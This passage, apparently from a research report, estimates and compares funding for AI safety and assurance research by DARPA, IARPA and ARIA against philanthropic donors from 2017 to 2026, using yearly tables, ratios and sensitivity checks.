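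The DARPA figures use fiscal years in place of calendar years. ARIA's spending on mathematical AI safety rose too fast for this to work, so its figure for calendar 2025, £11.5 million, is a quarter of that spending in 2024–25 plus three quarters of it in 2025–26. Because ARIA's accounts end in March 2026, the low figure for 2026 covers only January to March ($4.8 million). The high figure, $28.8 million, adds nine months at £2.0 million a month, the rate ARIA would need to finish its programme on time.

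IARPA's TrojAI cost an estimated $2.9 million to $14.0 million a year, with the total spread over 2020 to 2024. BENGAL began in either 2024 or 2026, so its estimate for each year from 2024 to 2026 ranges from zero to $10.9 million, although it can't have cost $10.9 million in all three years.

ARIA's figures are actual spending, IARPA's are annualized costs, and DARPA's are the money available for the year, which its teams may spend somewhat later. Donors' figures are commitments, often for several years. The yearly table below therefore gives two ratios. One counts donors' commitments in full in the year they made them. The other spreads each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next two, to roughly approximate what researchers spent.

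Inflation affects sums over several years but not the ratio for any single year, where the same adjustment applies to both sides. The Department of Defense (2023) published its research budget requests in both current and constant dollars, and these imply that $1.00 in fiscal 2017 was worth $1.15 in fiscal 2023 prices. The series ends in fiscal 2024, so the estimate for 2025 assumes another 2 percent of inflation.

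| 2017 to 2025, millions of dollars | Agencies | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Current prices | 265–483 | 416–742 |
| Fiscal 2023 prices | 280–502 | 413–744 |

The ranges overlap in both rows, so the agencies may have matched or outspent donors over the nine years. With 2026 included, the ranges no longer overlap, because donors' low total is $656 million and the agencies' high total is $579 million.

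### 2017

In fiscal 2017, XAI had $11.1 million and was the only one of DARPA's six assurance programs with funding. IARPA hadn't started TrojAI, and ARIA didn't exist. Donors committed about $4 million, or about $35 million if Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI counts as safety research. The agencies therefore had $2.80 for every donor dollar if that grant is excluded, or $0.32 if it is included.

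The choice between calendar and fiscal years matters more here than it does for DARPA's whole budget, because DARPA's assurance money tripled in fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017. Three quarters of the fiscal 2017 figure plus a quarter of the fiscal 2018 figure gives $16.6 million for calendar 2017. The ratio would then range from 0.47 to 4.2, so it would still be unclear which side was larger.

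The narrow count excludes XAI, which leaves no agency spending. It still includes the donors' money, because Farquhar's 2017 survey covered only organizations concerned with superintelligent machines.

The broad count nearly triples DARPA's figure. DARPA's February 2018 budget book lists $13.0 million for MUSE, a program that used machine learning to find and repair software defects. The volume on applied computing lists $6.9 million for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated defenses against hacking. Together with XAI, the two programs total $31.0 million. The same volume lists $10.3 million for HACMS, the program on formally verified military software. HACMS relied on mathematical proof more than on AI, so only the high estimate of $41.3 million includes it.

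### 2021

The agency figures for 2021 are unofficial estimates based on the ranges for similar programs and on TrojAI's estimated cost. The low total for donors is the sum of four known gifts.

| 2021, millions of dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| XAI, final year | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Assured Autonomy | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| GARD | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| TrojAI | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| **Agencies** | **26.9** | **77.0** |
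| Two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Open Philanthropy's fellowships | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All other donors | 0 | 25.0 |
| **Donors** | **31.6** | **56.6** |

Dividing the agencies' low total by the donors' high total gives 0.47. Dividing the high total by the low one gives 2.4.

DARPA's own plans provide a loose check on these estimates. In February 2018, the agency expected to spend $81.9 million in fiscal 2021 on the project that contained XAI and Assured Autonomy. The high estimates for those two programs total $37 million, or 45 percent of that amount. That share is plausible because the two programs had 40 percent of the project's planned budget for fiscal 2018. But the fiscal 2021 plan isn't a firm ceiling, because DARPA's fiscal 2020 request for the project was 77 percent higher than its February 2018 plan for that year.

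The narrow count includes no agency funding, or up to $14.0 million if TrojAI belongs there. It includes at least $30.6 million from donors, because MIRI and CHAI both work on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

There are no program amounts for 2021, so the broad count assumes that funding for the extra programs that year was between their fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2018 totals. The fiscal 2017 total was $19.9 million without HACMS. The fiscal 2018 total was $61.0 million, made up of MUSE ($13.0 million), the botnet-hunting program HACCS ($15.2 million) and, on a generous reading, two programs on automated defense against network intruders ($16.8 million) and phishing ($16.0 million). Adding this range to the agencies' middle count gives $47 million to $138 million for 2021.

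### 2025

| 2025, millions of dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| ANSR | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| AIQ | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| SABER | 0 | 10.0 |
| BENGAL | 0 | 10.9 |
| ARIA's mathematical AI safety | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| **Agencies** | **44.3** | **81.2** |
| Coefficient Giving | 157.0 | 157.0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | 10.0 |
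| Longview and Macroscopic | 0 | 90.0 |
| **Donors** | **186.0** | **295.0** |

The low figure for SABER is zero because DARPA's award to BAE Systems is dated 1 February 2026. The ratio of agency to donor funding is between 0.15 and 0.44, so donors committed $2.30 to $6.70 for every agency dollar.

Under the narrow count, the agencies' total is at most $15.3 million, all of it from ARIA. Nobody has published the share of donors' technical grants that would qualify. In 2024, a little over half of Open Philanthropy's technical money went to benchmarks, most of which the narrow count excludes, and some of the rest went to work such as robustness. For 2025, a share between a quarter and three quarters seems reasonable, which puts the donors' total between $47 million and $221 million.

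The broad count uses the same additions to the agencies' total as in 2021, which is a weak assumption after seven years of new programs. The donors' total also grows, because Coefficient Giving committed $194 million to security and fieldbuilding on top of its technical grants. An unknown part of the $194 million was for security research, so the donors' total could be anywhere from $186 million to $489 million.

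| Year | Count | Agencies ($ million) | Donors ($ million) | Agency money per donor dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Narrow | 0 | 4–35 | 0 |
| 2017 | Middle | 11 | 4–35 | 0.32–2.8 |
| 2017 | Broad | 31–41 | 4–35 | 0.89–10 |
| 2021 | Narrow | 0–14 | 31–57 | 0–0.46 |
| 2021 | Middle | 27–77 | 32–57 | 0.47–2.4 |
| 2021 | Broad | 47–138 | 32–57 | 0.83–4.4 |
| 2025 | Narrow | 0–15 | 47–221 | 0–0.33 |
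| 2025 | Middle | 44–81 | 186–295 | 0.15–0.44 |
| 2025 | Broad | 64–142 | 186–489 | 0.13–0.76 |

Donors were ahead in 2025 under all three counts. In 2021 they were ahead only under the narrow one.

### The ratio in every year

The table uses the middle count. A ratio above 1 means the agencies had more money. The last column starts in 2019 because spreading commitments over three years requires figures from the two previous years.

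| Year | Agencies ($ million) | Donors' commitments ($ million) | Ratio | Ratio with donors' money spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 4–35 | 0.32–2.8 | — |
| 2018 | 33 | 6–12 | 2.8–5.5 | — |
| 2019 | 36 | 6–12 | 3.0–6.1 | 1.8–6.8 |
| 2020 | 57–92 | 5–25 | 2.3–18 | 3.5–16 |
| 2021 | 27–77 | 32–57 | 0.47–2.4 | 0.86–5.4 |
| 2022 | 13–51 | 52–101 | 0.13–0.98 | 0.21–1.7 |
| 2023 | 23–50 | 61–90 | 0.25–0.82 | 0.28–1.0 |
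| 2024 | 21–52 | 64–115 | 0.18–0.82 | 0.21–0.88 |
| 2025 | 44–81 | 186–295 | 0.15–0.44 | 0.27–0.78 |
| 2026 | 22–96 | 240–993 | 0.02–0.40 | 0.05–0.59 |

Measured by commitments, it is unclear whether the agencies or donors were ahead in 2017 and 2021. Donors were only just ahead in 2022, when the high estimate for the agencies was $51 million and the low estimate for donors was $52 million. Measured by estimated spending, the leader is unclear from 2021 to 2023, and donors are clearly ahead only from 2024. Donors could therefore have overtaken the agencies as early as 2021 or as late as 2024.

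The ends of each range are unlikely because they combine the lowest estimate for one side with the highest for the other. The ranges also depend on a given set of assumptions, so the true value could fall outside them if, for example, DARPA ran an assurance program that isn't among the six.

### What moved the ratio

XAI and Assured Autonomy account for all of the agencies' assurance spending before fiscal 2020. DARPA's spending on them tripled between fiscal 2017 and 2018, while donors' technical grants stayed small apart from the OpenAI award. GARD and TrojAI then began, and the agencies' total peaked in 2020 at between $57 million and $92 million.

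The balance then shifted toward donors. DARPA's XAI program ended in 2021 and Assured Autonomy around 2022, before ANSR had started. Cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and a five-year grant to CHAI raised donors' commitments in 2021, followed in 2022 by Open Philanthropy's large grants to Redwood Research and for alignment work on deep learning. Using the midpoint of each range, the agencies' total fell by a little over half between 2020 and 2022, while the donors' total rose fivefold. The growth in donations therefore did more to reverse the balance than the end of DARPA's programs did, though the ranges are so wide that their midpoints are only rough guides.

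The collapse of FTX is harder to see in the ratio. The FTX Future Fund's $32 million appears only in the high estimate of philanthropic funding for 2022. Without it, the bottom of that year's range would be 0.19 instead of 0.13. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $30 million, which made up much of the loss, and agency spending was too close to its lowest level for the agencies to regain the lead.

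ARIA's arrival had a larger effect. Its $15.3 million was 19 to 35 percent of the agencies' total in 2025, and without it the ratio of agency to donor funding would have been 0.10 to 0.35. The agencies' combined funding probably grew that year, but the ratio still fell. Coefficient Giving alone increased its technical grants by $111 million, more than the high estimate of the agencies' total.

The gap widened in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is comparable to the three agencies' total for the nine years from 2017 to 2025 ($265 million to $483 million).

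### Classified spending

If DARPA and IARPA fund classified AI assurance work worth a tenth of their visible total, only 2022 changes, becoming undecided with a ratio of up to 1.1. If the classified work is worth half of the visible total, 2023 and 2024 also become undecided, with ratios of up to 1.2, and the 2025 ratio rises to between 0.20 and 0.61, so donors still spend more that year.

It is not absurd to assume that hidden AI assurance work equals half of the visible spending at DARPA and IARPA. In 2025 that would be $15 million to $33 million, or 2 to 3 percent of the $974 million that DARPA requested for its largest known classified project for fiscal 2026. But there is little reason to expect that project to include AI assurance. The Congressional Research Service (2024) places the Pentagon's classified research under budget activity 6.7, which pays for improvements to systems already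 in use, although DARPA's own classified project is in advanced technology development. Even using the highest estimate for the agencies and the lowest for donors, the agencies would have needed $105 million of hidden work to match donors in 2025, 1.6 times the visible spending at DARPA and IARPA.

### Spreading one large grant

Spreading the OpenAI grant over its lifetime changes the comparison a lot in some years and hardly at all in others. If the grant paid $10 million a year from 2017 to 2019, the donors' high figure for 2017 falls to $15 million and the low end of the agency-to-donor ratio rises to 0.74, so it is still unclear which side spent more that year. The agencies still spent more in 2018 and 2019, but by as little as 1.5 to 1.

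Spreading the CHAI grant over five years lowers both donor figures for 2021 by $8.8 million and changes the ratio to between 0.56 and 3.4. The largest known multi-year grant for 2025 is $28.7 million over three years to the research laboratory FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That grant makes up nearly all of the "over $30 million" reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, so most of the money came from one funder. Counting only a third of the grant in 2025 raises the ratio slightly, to between 0.16 and 0.49.

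The 2026 ratio of government to philanthropic funding is the most sensitive to how grants are spread over time. Coefficient Giving hasn't said how long its $160 million grant to Resolution will last. Spreading it over three years would cut the low estimate of donor funding from $240 million to $133 million and raise the upper estimate of the ratio from 0.40 to 0.72. Spreading Redwood's two-year grant as well would raise it to 0.97. But the low estimate of donor funding includes only three of the year's grants, so the real ratio must be well below that.

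### Using announced sums

The ratio of agency to philanthropic funding changes greatly if budgets are counted when they are announced rather than when they are spent. ARIA spent about $2.3 million on mathematical AI safety in 2024. Counting the full £59 million budget of Safeguarded AI in that year instead would bring the agencies' total to $97–128 million and raise the ratio from 0.18–0.82 to 0.85–2.0. ARIA's contribution in 2025 would then be zero, and the ratio would fall to 0.10–0.35, even though the work of ARIA's researchers grew fastest that year.

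Including DARPA's AI Next campaign distorts the comparison even more, because most of its programs had nothing to do with assurance. At $400 million a year, it would raise agency spending to four to eight times donor funding in 2022. Including the $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute would instead lower the 2021 ratio of agency spending to donor funding to between 0.04 and 0.11.

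### Other public money

The ratio excludes public funders other than the three agencies. Donors remain ahead whether the Alignment Project's full $27.7 million is added to the agencies' 2026 total, which gives a ratio of 0.05 to 0.51, or to the donors' total, which gives 0.02 to 0.36.

University research could matter more. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates academic work on AI safety outside the main donors' grants at about $1 million a year, with an upper bound of $64 million. The upper bound would have put public money roughly level with or ahead of donors' money in 2023. His best guess is much lower because he thinks donors fund most of the academic groups that work on AI safety.

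### Does a dollar buy the same research?

One objection to this comparison is that a dollar from DARPA may buy less research than a dollar from a donor. Overhead, separate testing, and the cost of applying for and managing awards support this objection, but the cost of employing each researcher counts against it.

Overhead pays for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Federal agencies usually pay the rate that a university has negotiated with the government, which is often more than half of direct costs, while many foundations allow only 10 or 15 percent. At rates of 55 and 10 percent, $1 million of direct research requires a federal grant of $1.55 million or a foundation grant of $1.10 million, so an agency dollar funds as much direct research as 71 cents from a foundation. Subcontracting can add more overhead. Intel was the prime contractor for a GARD team that it led with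 Georgia Tech, so both organizations may have charged overhead.

This advantage applies mainly to university grants. Much of the donors' money goes to independent nonprofits, which pay their overhead out of the grant. McAleese found from tax returns that MIRI's total expenses were $1.60 for every dollar of wages, and Redwood's were $3.30. The spending beyond wages went on things like benefits, offices, travel and computing.

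Testing is a bigger difference. IARPA pays separate teams to check the researchers' results, while the evaluator in DARPA's XAI program had a smaller role. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) explains that the evaluator defined a test framework, which the research teams used to test their own systems. Testing made up an assumed third to a half of TrojAI's total and an estimated 9 to 20 percent of BENGAL's. Whether to subtract this money is debatable, because testing is itself research and outside researchers still use TrojAI's test models. Subtracting half and adjusting for overhead leaves an agency dollar worth about 35 cents. At that rate, the 2025 ratio could be as low as 0.05, and the agencies' lead in 2018 could disappear.

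Agencies also tend to make larger awards:

| Funder | Size of award | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, XAI | $6–7 million | Estimated lifetime cost per team |
| DARPA, ANSR | $5.4 million | SRI's award |
| DARPA, SABER | $3.9 million | BAE Systems' award |
| ARIA, all programmes | about $3.4 million | Average per team |
| Alignment Project | about $0.6 million | Average per project |
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety | $1.67 million | Average; the median is $0.26 million |
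| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI safety | $0.27 million | Average; the median is $0.10 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, AI safety | $0.025 million | Median |

ARIA's average comes from its accounts, which list £514.1 million in active agreements and more than 200 teams. The Alignment Project's average comes from the £27 million that UK AISI reported for 60 grants.

Small awards have higher administrative costs per dollar of research. If proposals and reports take six weeks of a researcher's time, worth about $35,000, that is 0.5 percent of an XAI award, 14 percent of Open Philanthropy's median grant, and more than a typical Long-Term Future Fund grant. In practice, small funders ask for much less paperwork, so the real difference is smaller. It has probably shrunk further since 2025, because Coefficient Giving has made grants of tens of millions of dollars.

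Agencies may still get more people for their money, because so much of it pays for students. TrojAI's planned budget, estimated earlier at $2.4 million to $4.9 million a year, would have supported 18 to 22 full-time equivalents at $135,000 to $223,000 each. A nonprofit that pays $200,000 salaries and has expenses like MIRI's or Redwood's spends $320,000 to $660,000 per employee. So an agency dollar buys 1.4 to 4.9 times as much working time excluding testing costs, and 0.7 to 3.3 times as much including them. Applying those factors to the 2025 ratio gives a range of 0.11 to 1.4.

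Defense contractors and research companies lead many of DARPA's teams, and donors fund many university laboratories. The top of that range would put the agencies ahead only if they paid mostly for students and donors paid only for nonprofits as expensive as Redwood, so it doesn't apply. An hour of a doctoral student's time isn't worth the same as an hour of an experienced researcher's. These differences could change the ratio by a factor of two or three in either direction, which makes the results for the early years and 2022 to 2024 less certain but probably doesn't reverse the result for 2025.

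### How do AI companies compare?

No current estimate of what AI companies spend on safety research is reliable. McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year for four companies dates from around 2023. He guessed the size of each safety team (10 to 40 people at Anthropic, for example) and multiplied it by about twice the typical salary, or $300,000 to $600,000 per person. He expected the result to be too low, partly because companies such as OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than the nonprofits on which he based the doubling.

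For 2023, that estimate would put the companies' spending at about the same level as that of the three agencies, which had $23 million to $50 million, and below that of donors, who committed $61 million to $90 million. The estimate is much too old to use for 2025 or 2026. At $600,000 per person, 74 to 135 safety researchers across the whole industry would cost as much as the agencies' 2025 total, and 310 to 490 would cost as much as the donors' commitments. Computing would add to that and could easily cost more than the salaries.
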